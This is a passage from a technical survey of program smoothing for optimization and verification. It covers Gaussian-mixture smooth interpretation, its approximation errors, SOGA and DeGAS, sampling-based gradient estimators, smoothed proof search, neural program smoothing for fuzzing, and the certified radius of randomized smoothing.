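At x = −0.75 the algorithm returns about −0.17. The program never outputs a negative number, so no average of its outputs, with Gaussian or any other noise, could produce this value. This is also the lowest point on the computed curve. The computed slope is negative to the left of it, while the exact average rises everywhere. A search for the minimum would therefore settle in a dip that neither the program nor its exact average has. The dip lies at −0.75σ and has depth 0.17σ, so it shrinks as a search reduces σ.

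Most merges are much less damaging than this. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama continue the example with a second program, which keeps x if it exceeds 5 and otherwise adds 5. Nearly all the weight ends up in components with means of 5.5 and 5, and the path for x > 5 receives two components with weights of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁸. (The paper's list swaps the two branches by mistake.) With a limit of three components, Restrict merges the two tiny ones, and the output hardly changes. The smaller one represents values that the first program had set to exactly 0, so it should not exist. It exists because the assignment left their deviation at 1.

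### The four approximations

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger sort the algorithm's inaccuracies into four approximations:

1. The inputs to every operation are independent.
2. The result of every operation is Gaussian.
3. A branch changes a component's weight but does not truncate its Gaussian.
4. A fixed number of components represents all the paths.

Independence fails when a program uses a variable twice. Suppose it copies x into a and b and then computes c = a − b, which is always 0. If a and b were independent, the variance of c would be 2σ², and a later test of c > 0 would succeed half the time instead of never.

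Because the algorithm does not truncate components, it also makes errors when a program tests the same variable again. In the example at x = 0.5, the component on the path for x > 0 still has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If the program tests x > 0 a second time on that path, the algorithm sends 31% of the component's weight to a branch that no run can reach.

In Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger's version of the algorithm, an assignment also updates the deviation, using the slope of the assigned expression. Their automatic differentiation also tracks how every intermediate variable depends on the original inputs, which can repair some of the errors. For c = a − b, it gives a slope of zero with respect to x and therefore the correct variance, zero. The same information allows approximate truncation at branches. In preliminary experiments, they tried both repairs and found the benefit tiny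 compared with the error from the fixed number of components, so they turned to the merging rule instead.

### How merging brings back jumps

A merge does not change the mean of the whole mixture, so if the program ended immediately afterwards, its output would be the same. A merge can cause errors at later branches, because the merged component may lie where neither of the originals did. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger give the example of a variable that is 0 on one path and 1 on another. Merging the two paths with equal weights creates a Gaussian centred on 0.5, a value the variable never takes. In the gearbox simulation from the 2010 paper, one variable holds the number of the next gear, so merging a path about to engage second gear with one about to engage fourth would give third.

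Merging also makes the output jump, because a tiny change in the input can change which pair of components Restrict merges. Suppose that a variable y is near 0, near 1 or near 2 on three paths of equal weight, each with negligible spread, and that Restrict may keep only two components. If the largest value is slightly above 2, the values 0 and 1 are the closest pair, and Restrict merges them into a component centred on 0.5. If it is slightly below 2, Restrict merges 1 and 2 into a component centred on 1.5. The merged component has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in both cases. If the program then tests whether y > 1.2, the algorithm computes a probability of 0.39 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, while the correct value is 0.33 in both. The computed function therefore jumps by almost 0.1 as the input moves the largest value across 2, although the exact average is continuous there.

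Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama acknowledged this and measured it on a controller that turns a wheel to a target angle and can apply a brake. They plotted the smoothed error against one of the controller's parameters, with σ = 0.2 and limits of 30, 60, 90 and 150 components. The limit made little difference over most of the range. At higher values of the parameter, the wheel became unstable and the differences between paths began to matter. The curve for 30 components had large jumps there, while the curve for 150 had almost none. They call Restrict the only approximation that can introduce discontinuities, but the cut-off for loops can too, since a small change of input may add or remove an iteration. The weight involved is below 10⁻⁸.

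Raising the limit slows the computation, and no practical limit comes close to the number of paths. The experiments on the gearbox simulation used 80 components, but the simulation runs for 200 time steps with at least one branch in each, so it has on the order of 2²⁰⁰ paths.

Jumps matter more when a search follows slopes. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger compared the slope from smooth interpretation with a reference obtained by sampling, on a short artificial program in which later branches depend on earlier ones. With 32 tracked paths, the computed slope jumped erratically and in places had the wrong sign, which would make a descent method move in the wrong direction. On a simulation of four road junctions, eight paths were enough to compute the slopes accurately. On an epidemic simulation with 102 parameters, the computed slopes were much too small and sometimes zero. Tracking more paths did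 not reliably reduce the error.

They also tried three ways to limit the number of paths with less computation. One merges the paths with the most similar values regardless of weight, another merges the paths with the lowest weights, and the third discards the lowest-weight paths. Discarding was up to a hundred times faster per path than merging, but it loses all information about the discarded paths. None of these rules varies continuously with the input, so each can cause jumps. *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (2026) describes the opposite approach of computing exact slopes along the one path that a run takes, accepting that these slopes carry no information about the other branches.

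### Bounding a program from above and below

In 2011 Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama designed a different interpreter whose errors they could control. It replaces the program with two simpler ones, an upper and a lower program, whose outputs bound the original's from above and below. It then averages each one exactly and returns the interval between the two averages.

The design treats a program as a collection of paths, each with a condition on the input and a formula for the output. One of the paper's examples first adds 2 to x. If the result is positive, the program doubles it. Otherwise it adds 3 and then, if the result is below 10, adds 1. The code has three paths, but no input can take one of them. The whole program therefore reduces to two formulas:

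- if x ≤ −2, the output is x + 6
- if x > −2, the output is 2x + 4

The output drops from 4 to 0 as x passes −2. Each path has a linear formula on an interval, and such a piece has an exact average. If a piece equals αx + γ for a < x < b and 0 elsewhere, its average is

$$(\alpha x+\gamma)\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{b-x}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a-x}{\sigma}\right)\right]+\sigma\alpha\left[\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{a-x}{\sigma}\right)-\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{b-x}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

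Adding the averages of the two pieces gives 2.40 at x = −2 with σ = 1. The second bracket accounts for the truncation that the 2010 algorithm leaves out.

With several inputs, the same calculation works if the condition restricts each input to its own interval, so that the path's region is a box. The integral over the box then splits into one-dimensional integrals of this kind, because the noise on each input is independent. A path with a slanted boundary, such as x₁ > x₂, has no such formula in general. The interpreter encloses the path's region in a box and finds one linear function that lies above the path's output everywhere in the box and another that lies below it. The two functions must also enclose 0 in the rest of the box, because the path contributes 0 outside its region.

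The interpreter finds these boxes and functions by abstract interpretation, a standard technique that computes from a program's code bounds valid for every run. It keeps at most N boxes and, when there are more, replaces pairs with a looser common bound. To make sure the analysis of loops finishes, it uses widening, which loosens the bounds until further iterations no longer change them.

This interpreter also merges paths, but its output has no jumps. It constructs the upper and lower programs once, before x or σ is chosen, so changing the input cannot change which paths it merges, whereas the 2010 algorithm selects the paths to merge separately for each input.

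### Soundness and robustness

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama define three properties that an approximate smooth interpreter should have, and prove that theirs has them.

An interpreter is sound if its interval always contains the exact Gaussian average. The proof relies on the Gaussian weights being positive, which means that if one function is at least as large as another at every point, its average is at least as large too. The original program lies between the lower and upper programs, so its average lies between theirs.

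Robustness requires the ends of the interval to have derivatives of every order with respect to the inputs, and the first derivatives must not exceed some linear function of x and σ. To prove this, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama differentiate the Gaussian density instead of the program, as in the proof of the Lipschitz constant. The result is a finite sum of one-dimensional integrals, with one group for each box. Some of these integrals stay bounded for every x, and the others grow at most in proportion to x. They all contain the factor 1/σ², so the theorem requires σ to stay above some fixed positive number. Any proof would need a condition like this, because even a smoothed step function gets steeper without limit as σ approaches zero.

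The paper adds that robustness makes the gradient Lipschitz-continuous, which many optimization methods need to perform well. The definition alone does not ensure this. For example, sin(x²) has a slope of at most 2|x|, which the definition allows, but the slope changes faster and faster as x grows.

Robustness in σ similarly bounds the derivative with respect to σ. This matters because each stage of the search starts from the minimum found at the previous, larger σ, which would be useless if the function changed drastically between stages. The proof follows the same steps, using the derivative of the density with respect to σ, and again requires σ to stay above a fixed positive number. For the program that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the exact average has derivative φ(x/σ) with respect to σ, which is at most 0.40. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes the average by at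 most 0.20 at any input.

These guarantees require linear assignments, so they don't cover programs that multiply two variables, as the gearbox simulation does when it squares the car's speed. The requirement on σ is easier to meet, because the 2010 search stops reducing σ once it falls below a threshold.

None of the three properties limits the width of the interval. For example, suppose a program returns 1 if x₁ > x₂ and 0 otherwise. The smallest box that contains the region x₁ > x₂ is the whole plane, and a linear function that is at least 1 on that region and at least 0 elsewhere must be constant. The best upper program therefore returns 1 everywhere, and the best lower program returns 0 everywhere. The interpreter returns the interval from 0 to 1 at every input, which is sound but cannot guide a search.

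Merging paths can remove a bound. A program that computes the absolute value of x has two paths, which return x and −x, and no straight line lies above both everywhere. If the limit on boxes forces the interpreter to merge these paths, the merged path has no upper bound.

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama report no experiments with the interpreter, so nobody knows how wide its intervals would be on programs such as the thermostat. They also do not specify which number in the interval a search should minimise. They later released a tool, *Euler*, which implements the 2010 algorithm. A guaranteed interval might also help certify robustness, since a robustness certificate requires a lower bound on a class probability.

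### Truncation by moment matching, and DeGAS

*Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (Randone, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method for probabilistic programs, called second-order Gaussian approximation (SOGA), that keeps the Gaussian mixture and corrects the rule for branches. When a branch cuts a Gaussian, SOGA computes the mean and variance of the part that remains and replaces that part with an ordinary Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. It also tracks covariances, which record how variables move together, so it does not assume that the variables are independent.

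To apply SOGA to the earlier example, one can write the noise into the program by drawing x from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The part of this distribution above zero has mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.70, and SOGA replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and deviation. Multiplying 1.01 by the weight of 0.69 gives 0.70, the exact average. The replacement still has the wrong shape, because about 7% of it lies below zero, where the truncated distribution has no probability. A second test of x > 0 on the same path would wrongly send that 7% down the false branch, compared with 31% under the 2010 rule.

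Randone and colleagues prove that matching more moments of the distribution at each step can make this remaining error arbitrarily small. Under mild conditions, the result converges to the program's exact output distribution as the number of matched moments grows. The first two moments determine the mean and variance, and higher moments describe features such as asymmetry. SOGA matches only the first two because matching more requires solving systems of polynomial equations for which no general formula exists. The theorem gives no guarantee about the error when only two moments are matched.

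SOGA's result is not always differentiable in the program's parameters. The formula for a Gaussian density with several variables divides by the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures how much volume the distribution fills. If a program sets y to a constant, or to x + 1, the distribution lies on a line and the determinant is zero. DeGAS, a differentiable version that Randone and colleagues published in January 2026, adds Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ε to variables like y. If x has variance 1 and y := x + 1, the determinant rises from 0 to ε².

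The added noise could change the results of later tests. For example, if a program sets x to 0 and then requires x ≥ 0, the requirement always holds, but with noise added to x it holds only half the time. DeGAS therefore moves the thresholds for noisy variables by a margin δ. It replaces x ≥ 0 by x > −δ, which holds with probability Φ(δ/ε), and x > 0 by x > δ, which holds with probability Φ(−δ/ε). These probabilities approach the correct values of 1 and 0 as ε shrinks, provided that δ shrinks more slowly than ε. The experiments used δ = √ε with ε = 0.001, so the margin was about 32 standard deviations.

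Randone and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive ε, DeGAS's output density and the probability of each path are differentiable in the program's parameters. They also prove that the output distribution converges to SOGA's as ε goes to zero, provided that δ also goes to zero and the ratio of δ to the standard deviation of each noisy variable it applies to goes to infinity. SOGA's distribution is itself approximate, so reducing ε does not remove the Gaussian approximations that SOGA makes at branches.

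The noise ε has a narrower purpose than σ in smooth interpretation. One of the paper's examples draws x from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then sets y to −1 if x < θ and to 1 otherwise. The program's own randomness already makes the probability of the first path, Φ(θ/σ), smooth in the parameter θ. The noise only turns the two exact values of y into narrow bell curves, so that y has a density.

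In the experiments, this extra noise made almost no difference when ε was small. Randone and colleagues compared the mean of one variable in each of thirteen programs under DeGAS and under SOGA, and the two means agreed to three decimal places. They also used DeGAS to recover the known parameters of twelve programs from simulated data, with different values of ε. The errors were nearly identical for values of 0.01 and below, but at ε = 0.1 they rose sharply in three programs. In one of these, a model of whether grass is wet, the average relative error rose from 4% to 70%.

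DeGAS handles only programs without loops, so a user must write out every iteration. In the reported experiments it merged no components. This avoids the jumps that merging causes, but the running time can double with each additional test. The wet-grass model has only six variables but many nested branches, and fitting its four parameters took DeGAS 318 seconds, compared with 58 seconds for a standard sampling method.

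## Tuning a program through its smoothed version

How well a parameter search works on a smoothed program depends on how much noise the search adds and how it finds the slope.

### Starting wide and narrowing

Suppose that a search for the minimum of the two-input program starts at (−1, 1), one unit to the left of the region where the program returns −2. All nearby points return 0, so the original slope in x₁ is 0. The slope of the Gaussian average in x₁ is

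$$-\frac{2}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x_1}{\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

At (−1, 1) this slope is about −0.41 for σ = 1. For σ = 0.1 its size is about 10⁻²¹, practically 0 again. Too much noise also flattens the slope, to −0.04 for σ = 10. At a distance D from a single step, the slope is largest when σ = D, but an engineer seldom knows how far away the next step is.

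Wide smoothing can also move the minimum to a bad place. Suppose that an error equals 2 when x is below 0, 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Setting the derivative of its Gaussian average to zero gives a single minimum at

$$x=\tfrac12+\sigma^2\ln 2 .$$

The taller wall on the left pushes the minimum of the smoothed error to the right. With σ = 1, the minimum lies at 1.19, where the original error is 1. With σ = 0.5, it lies at 0.67, where the original error is 0.

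Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama therefore use several widths in turn:

1. Choose a random starting point and a large σ.
2. Run Nelder–Mead search on the smoothed error until the best value hardly changes between iterations.
3. Reduce σ and search again from the point just found, until σ falls below a threshold.
4. Compute the original error at the final point, and keep the point if this error is the lowest so far.
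5. Return to step 1 until time runs out.

In the three-level example, the stage with σ = 1 ends at 1.19, and the next stage starts there and moves to 0.67. For the two-input program, the smoothed value keeps falling as the search moves from (−1, 1) towards the upper right. It has no minimum, so the search stops when further decreases become negligible. At (3, 3), the smoothed value for σ = 1 is −1.995, and the original program returns exactly −2.

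Narrowing the smoothing does not always lead to the best settings. Suppose the error is 1 lower than elsewhere for x between 0 and 4, and 2 lower for x between 10 and 10.5. Very wide smoothing weights each dip by its width times its depth, so the wide dip has weight 4 and the narrow dip has weight 1. The smoothed minimum starts near 3.65, then moves to the middle of the wide dip as σ shrinks and stays there. Random restarts help only if the initial σ is small enough for the narrow dip to have its own minimum in the smoothed error.

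### The 2010 experiments

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama tested smoothing on three control programs. For the thermostat, they plotted the error against its two thresholds. Without smoothing, the plot has square plateaus where the slope is zero but the error is far from its minimum. They smoothed the error with σ of about 0.7, 2.2 and 7.1, letting the symbolic algorithm keep only two components. The slope became more uniform as σ grew. They report that the search then converged rapidly, but they don't give the number of runs or the final errors.

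The gearbox program simulates a car with five gears, each most efficient at a different speed. Its four parameters are the speeds at which the controller shifts up. Every shift disengages the gearbox for 0.8 seconds, during which drag slows the car. The error measures how far the car's speed is from a target speed over 20 seconds, so a low error means the car reaches the target quickly. The correct shift speeds are 14, 24, 40 and 65.

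Each gearbox search started with all four thresholds at the same value, either 50, 40 or 30. From each start, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama ran one search with almost no smoothing, one with σ = 1.5 and one with σ = 5. From 50 and 40, the nearly unsmoothed search stayed on a plateau where its error never changed, while the smoothed searches quickly found good, though not necessarily optimal, thresholds. From 30, the nearly unsmoothed search found a better solution than the smoothed searches.

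Further plots, each varying one threshold and keeping the other three at their correct values, help to explain this result. The unsmoothed error is well behaved in the middle of the range and has plateaus and jumps towards the edges. A search that starts in the middle therefore doesn't need smoothing, which only shifts the minimum. The smoothed error can also still have poor local minima. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama recommend solving both problems by starting with a large σ and reducing it, but these runs kept σ constant to isolate its effect, so they did not test that remedy. The paper's introduction states that Nelder–Mead search alone cannot find parameters for these applications, which is too strong given the result from 30.

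The third program controls a motorized wheel that must turn from 2 radians to π and arrive at a set time. The program's eleven parameters are three coefficients for the motor and eight numbers that determine when to brake. The error is 0 if the wheel ends within 0.00001 radians of the target, and 10 otherwise. Almost every setting therefore returns 10, which is the worst case for a local search. With σ = 0.01, 90 iterations produced a controller that turned the wheel steadily and braked after about six time units to stop it in the right place. With almost no smoothing, the search produced a controller that braked the whole time while the wheel drifted.

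When Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama plotted the wheel's error against one coefficient, smoothing again shifted the minima and added a new one near −0.1. They suggest that the new minimum reflects a real one in another dimension. This is possible because the noise changes every parameter at once, so the average at a point on the plotted line includes settings that are not on the line. They do not locate the real minimum.

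It is also unclear how much Gaussian averaging helped the search. If the noise spread the wheel's final angle evenly over just a tenth of a radian, the angle would fall inside the target window about once in 5,000 runs, and the exact average would dip only from 10 to 9.998. The published curves dip much further, so the slopes that guided the search probably came in large part from the symbolic approximation.

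The 2010 evidence consists of plots from three programs. It includes no running times and no success rates over many random starts. In the guide to their tool Euler, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama reported how often searches succeeded on a fourth program, which parks a car between two others. Its four parameters are two times at which the steering changes and two turning speeds. They ran 100 searches from random starts, this time reducing σ in stages. With smoothing, 68 of the 100 searches reached the lowest error found, 10.6. Without smoothing, only 26 searches ended with an error between 10 and 15, and the most common error was 40, which corresponds to a badly parked car.

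The guide prints one solution with an error of 10.6 in which both steering times are negative. The controller therefore skips the straight reversing the programmer intended and makes both steering changes in the first time step. The search could return negative times because it minimized an error that did not require them to be positive.

### Estimating the slope from samples

With many parameters, following the slope is usually more efficient than Nelder–Mead search. Running the original program on random inputs gives an estimate of the slope.

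Averaging the program's ordinary derivatives at noisy inputs misses every jump, as the step function showed. For a function of one input that jumps by J at a threshold a, and is otherwise smooth, the slope of the Gaussian average is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f'(x+\varepsilon)\,]\;+\;\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-a}{\sigma}\right).$$

Averaging ordinary derivatives gives only the first term. The second term comes from noisy inputs that cross the threshold as x moves, and derivatives taken on either side of the threshold do not include it.

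*Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) gives a short example of this problem. Its function of θ is −θ²/2, plus 1 if θ plus standard normal noise is at least 0. The average ordinary derivative is −θ, so a search for the maximum stops at θ = 0. The true slope of the average is −θ + φ(θ), where φ is the standard normal density, and it is zero at θ ≈ 0.37. The average there is 0.58, compared with 0.50 at θ = 0. Taking more samples would not help, because the estimate would still converge to −θ instead of the true slope.

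Random finite differences include the jumps. The method draws a random vector u whose entries are independent standard normal variables, runs the program at x and at x + σu, and uses the change in output:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(x+\sigma u)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,u\right].$$

This is the earlier identity that moves the derivative onto the Gaussian density, with f(x) subtracted. The subtraction does not change the mean, because u has mean zero.

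On the two-input program at (−1, 1) with σ = 1, a sample contributes nothing unless the noise moves it into the region where the program returns −2, which happens with probability 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.13. Those samples contribute −3.05 on average to the slope in x₁, and 0.13 × (−3.05) gives about −0.41, the correct slope. With 100 samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11. With σ = 0.1, essentially no sample reaches the region.

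Subtracting f(x) matters a great deal in practice. REINFORCE, a related method common in reinforcement learning, leaves it out when applied in this way. Adding 1,000 to every output of the two-input program changes neither the true slope nor the error of the finite differences, but REINFORCE would need roughly 800,000 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

Random finite differences also become noisier as the number of parameters grows. Each pair of runs gives one change in output, which mixes the effects of all the parameters. If 1,600 parameters influence the output equally and linearly, the estimate of one slope from a single pair has a standard deviation 40 times the slope.

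Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger designed an estimator that separates these effects. It runs the program on noisy inputs, averages the ordinary derivatives computed by automatic differentiation, and adds the contribution of each branch. To estimate a branch's contribution, it records each sample's distance from the threshold, uses these distances to estimate the density of samples there, and multiplies this density by the slope of the branch condition and by the outputs on either side. For the branch x₁ > 0 at (−1, 1), the density at the threshold is 0.24. Crossing the threshold changes the output by −2, but only when the noisy x₂ is positive, which has probability 0.84. The product is again −0.41.

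This estimator is biased because it uses samples that are not exactly at the threshold and handles some interactions between branches with a heuristic. It also needs enough samples at every branch. Deeply nested branches receive few samples, so Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger rewrote the nested branches in their test programs as sequences of separate branches.

### Symbolic smoothing against sampling

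In 2010, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected sampling because they expected it to miss important executions and usually give a "hopelessly inaccurate" average. Sampling does fail this way on some programs. If a path has a one-in-a-million probability and returns a million, it adds 1 to the average, but 1,000 samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. However, tuning requires only a roughly correct direction, and a rare path matters less when its output is similar to those of other paths.

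Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger compared the two approaches in 2023 with DiscoGrad, a tool that converts C++ programs into versions with smoothed slopes. Their 3,310 runs on four simulations took about 3,085 hours of processor time. They paired every slope estimator with the same optimizer, Adam, which is standard for training neural networks. They also tested two methods that need no slopes: a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of candidates, and simulated annealing, which makes random moves and accepts fewer bad ones over time. For each problem, they tried nine combinations of σ and step size and reported each method's best result, judging all solutions on the original program.

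| Problem | Parameters | Symbolic smoothing | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner controlled by a neural network | 82 | Among the two best methods | Random finite differences among the two best |
| Booking limits for a hotel | 56 | Revenue of about 53,200 | About the same revenue |
| Epidemic fitted to a recorded outbreak | 102 | Too slow to compete | Random finite differences reached the best result, but late |
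| Timing of traffic lights | 100 to 1,600 | Not competitive with 100 parameters, no substantial progress with 400 | Best at every size |

Symbolic smoothing did well when there were few branches or when different branches led to similar results. With four traffic junctions, its slopes were more accurate than those of any sampling method. For the air conditioner, its slopes were much too small but followed the right trend. This probably did little harm, since Adam adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent slopes. On the larger traffic problems, following and merging paths left it too little time to make progress.

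Sampling was the more reliable approach. Random finite differences gave good results on all four problems, although they treat the program as a black box. The estimator that examines each branch did far better than the others on the largest traffic problem, a grid of 40 by 40 junctions, where it had to separate the effects of 1,600 parameters. REINFORCE generally did poorly. It needed orders of magnitude more samples than the other sampling methods to reach the same accuracy, as expected given that it lacks the subtraction.

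Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger conclude that searches using slopes consistently outperformed the global methods. Their epidemic results are an exception, because the genetic algorithm very quickly found a solution that random finite differences reached only at the end of the allotted time. But the genetic algorithm never improved on its starting point on the traffic grid with 100 junctions.

The comparison shows that the 2010 paper dismissed sampling too broadly. Like sampling, the symbolic algorithm does not guarantee coverage of the important paths in practice, because it merges or discards most of them. The comparison does not show what the 2010 search would have achieved, because none of the runs used Nelder–Mead search, and Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger left changing σ during a run to future work.

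### Later work on simulations and probabilistic programs

Many simulations are already random, which can make added noise unnecessary. If a simulated pedestrian chooses an exit partly at random, the probability of each choice may vary smoothly with the parameters, even though the result of any single run can jump. *Automatic Gradient Estimation for Calibrating Crowd Models with Discrete Decision Making* (2024) applies the branch-based estimator to such models. It notes that adding noise to the parameters can still speed up the search by making the objective less rugged. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) addresses the other weakness of sampling, noisy slope estimates, for simulations with discrete parameters, and does not need automatic differentiation.

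Simulated robots that touch objects pose a similar problem. If a gripper misses a cup by a millimetre, moving the gripper slightly has no effect on the cup, so the ordinary slope is zero. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger mention work in optimal control that uses a variant of random finite differences.

Several groups have tried to correct slopes that ignore branches in probabilistic programs. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) points out that the default estimation method in Pyro, a widely used system for such programs, assumes a differentiable model, which a branch on a random variable can violate. The paper's own system has no default method, so the user selects one for each random choice, and the system automatically checks that the method's assumptions hold.

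Khajwal and colleagues instead replace each branch with an S-shaped curve, which makes ordinary derivatives correct for the smoothed program. They prove that, for programs that pass certain automatic checks, a steep enough curve brings the smoothed problem as close to the original as the user wants. In their experiments, the search converged about as well as one using an existing unbiased estimator, and its slope estimates had orders of magnitude lower variance for equal computing time.

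Smoothing each branch separately can give a different result from averaging the whole program. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) illustrates this with a function that returns one value when x lies between a and b and another value otherwise. Replacing each comparison with an S-shaped curve and multiplying the results makes the same independence error as the 2010 algorithm's product rule. Suppose the function returns 1 between −0.1 and 0.1 and 0 elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the exact average is 0.08, but using Φ as the S-shaped curve for each comparison gives 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.29. As the interval shrinks to a point, the exact average goes to 0 but the product goes to 0.25. Branch-by-branch smoothing can therefore keep a narrow feature detectable during the search, but it misstates the feature's size.

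Sampling is not always the better method. Randone and colleagues found that DeGAS solved problems on which the sampling methods they compared did not converge. These problems were difficult because they placed conditions on continuous variables. For instance, a program may require a continuous variable to equal an observed value, which a random sample matches with probability zero. DeGAS computes the effect of such a condition from a formula. It can do this because its programs have no loops and use only a restricted set of operations, whereas the DiscoGrad simulations repeat their branches over many time steps.

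### Proving a property of the tuned program

Testing a candidate on the original program covers only the cases in the test, so a thermostat that follows its desired temperatures on those cases may still overheat the room on a cold day. In *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (2014), Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama developed a method that returns parameters only with a proof that they meet a requirement. The user supplies a program with missing parameters, a probability distribution for its inputs, and the requirement, such as that the room stays below 120 degrees with a probability of at least 0.9. The method also tries to keep the expected error low.

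The proof comes from an analyser that divides the possible inputs into regions and follows each region through the code. It tracks each region's total probability but not how that probability is distributed inside. Its bounds are always valid, but they can change abruptly when the edge of a region moves slightly. Suppose a program adds 5 to x if x exceeds 0.99 and subtracts 5 otherwise. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with probability 0.4, and between 2 and 3 with probability 0.6. All the probability in the lower region might lie just below 1, so the analyser must allow for outputs of up to 6 from that region and up to 8 from the upper one. Its upper bound on the mean output is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. If the lower region ends at 0.99 instead, none of it passes the test and the bound drops to about 3.2.

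Chaudhuri and colleagues smooth the analyser as well as the program. When a branch splits a region, they weight each part by its share of the region's volume. Only 1% of the lower region exceeds 0.99, so that part gets little weight, and with strong smoothing the two bounds differ by only about 0.1. These smoothed bounds are not valid. Both are below 3, although the analyser could not rule out a mean of up to 7.2 in the first case. The smoothed bounds approach the valid ones as the smoothing parameter goes to zero.

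The search minimizes the smoothed upper bound on the error plus a penalty for violating the requirement, reducing the smoothing in stages. It then runs the original analyser on the parameters it finds. If the analyser proves the requirement, the method returns the parameters; otherwise, it starts again from a random point. Because the guarantee depends only on this last check, an error in the smoothed bounds can slow the search but cannot make the method accept parameters without a proof. However, the method may never find parameters that pass.

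Chaudhuri and colleagues compared three searches on a thermostat and on a controller that steers an aircraft around another, with 80 random starts for each. One search used the smoothed analyser, another used the analyser without smoothing, and the third ran the program on sampled inputs. On the thermostat, the sampling search found the parameters with the lowest error, as measured by running the resulting programs. But for 60 of those 80 programs, the analyser could not prove that the probability of failure was below 2.5%, and for 10 it could not prove that it was below 50%. The analyser gives only upper limits, so the programs may have failed much less often.

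Smoothing the analyser lowered the thermostat's expected error by a small but significant amount, and had a large effect on the quality of the aircraft's parameters. It did not significantly improve the proved probability of failure in either case. Most of the improvement in safety came from searching with an analyser at all, smoothed or not.

### Learning a smooth stand-in

A neural network can also learn a smooth imitation of a program, without averaging it. She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, did this for fuzzing, which tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. They considered sampling too inaccurate and symbolic smoothing too slow for real software, so they trained a network to predict which branches an input would reach, and used its slopes to choose which bytes of the input to change. They reported that NEUZZ reached three times as many branches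 as ten existing fuzzers and found 31 bugs that the others had missed. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, repeated the comparison on 23 programs, using more than 11 years of processor time, and concluded that the original performance claims "do not hold". Standard fuzzers almost always beat NEUZZ, even in an improved version that Nicolae and colleagues wrote. They attributed part of the discrepancy to outdated test set-ups that slowed down the conventional fuzzers. They also found that the method is flawed because the network learns only about branches that earlier inputs have reached, so it cannot aim for new ones. A smooth imitation is also necessarily wrong at the jumps, which are the places a fuzzer most needs to find. Gaussian smoothing is wrong there too, but its error has a known form and shrinks predictably with σ, whereas a trained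 network's error depends on the inputs it was trained on.

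## Certifying a classifier from its behaviour under noise

A parameter search can rely on a rough average, but a robustness guarantee needs a theorem that converts class probabilities into a distance, and a way to estimate those probabilities without overstating them.

### The certified radius

Let A be the label that the smoothed classifier g returns at the input x, that is, the label with the largest class probability. Call this probability p_A, and let p_B be the largest class probability among the other labels. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A at every input whose distance from x is less than

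$$R \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The theorem makes no assumption about the base classifier, which may even make random choices. It still holds if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. The leading label does not need a majority. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, R is 0.36σ. With only two labels, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

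Distance here means the straight-line length of the change across all pixels, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could alter one value by 255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or a thousand values by 8 each.

### Finding the worst base classifier

The proof for two labels starts by fixing a shift δ of the input. We know only that the base classifier returns A with probability p when the noise is centred on x. If every such classifier returns A with probability above one half when the noise is centred on x + δ, then g returns A at x + δ. So the task is to find the base classifier that minimises this second probability.

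Some noisy inputs z are more likely after the shift and others less likely. The ratio of the two densities at z is

$$\frac{\varphi_{x+\delta,\sigma}(z)}{\varphi_{x,\sigma}(z)} \;=\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift, and it is smallest far behind x. The worst base classifier returns A exactly where the ratio is smallest, until it has used up the probability p. That region is the half-space

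$$S=\{z:\ \delta\cdot(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\}.$$

No other region is worse. Take any region T that also has probability p under noise centred on x. The part of T outside S and the part of S outside T then have equal probabilities. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of S. Moving the centre to x + δ multiplies the probability of the first part by at least t and that of the second by at most t, so T is at least as probable as S after the shift. This is the argument behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

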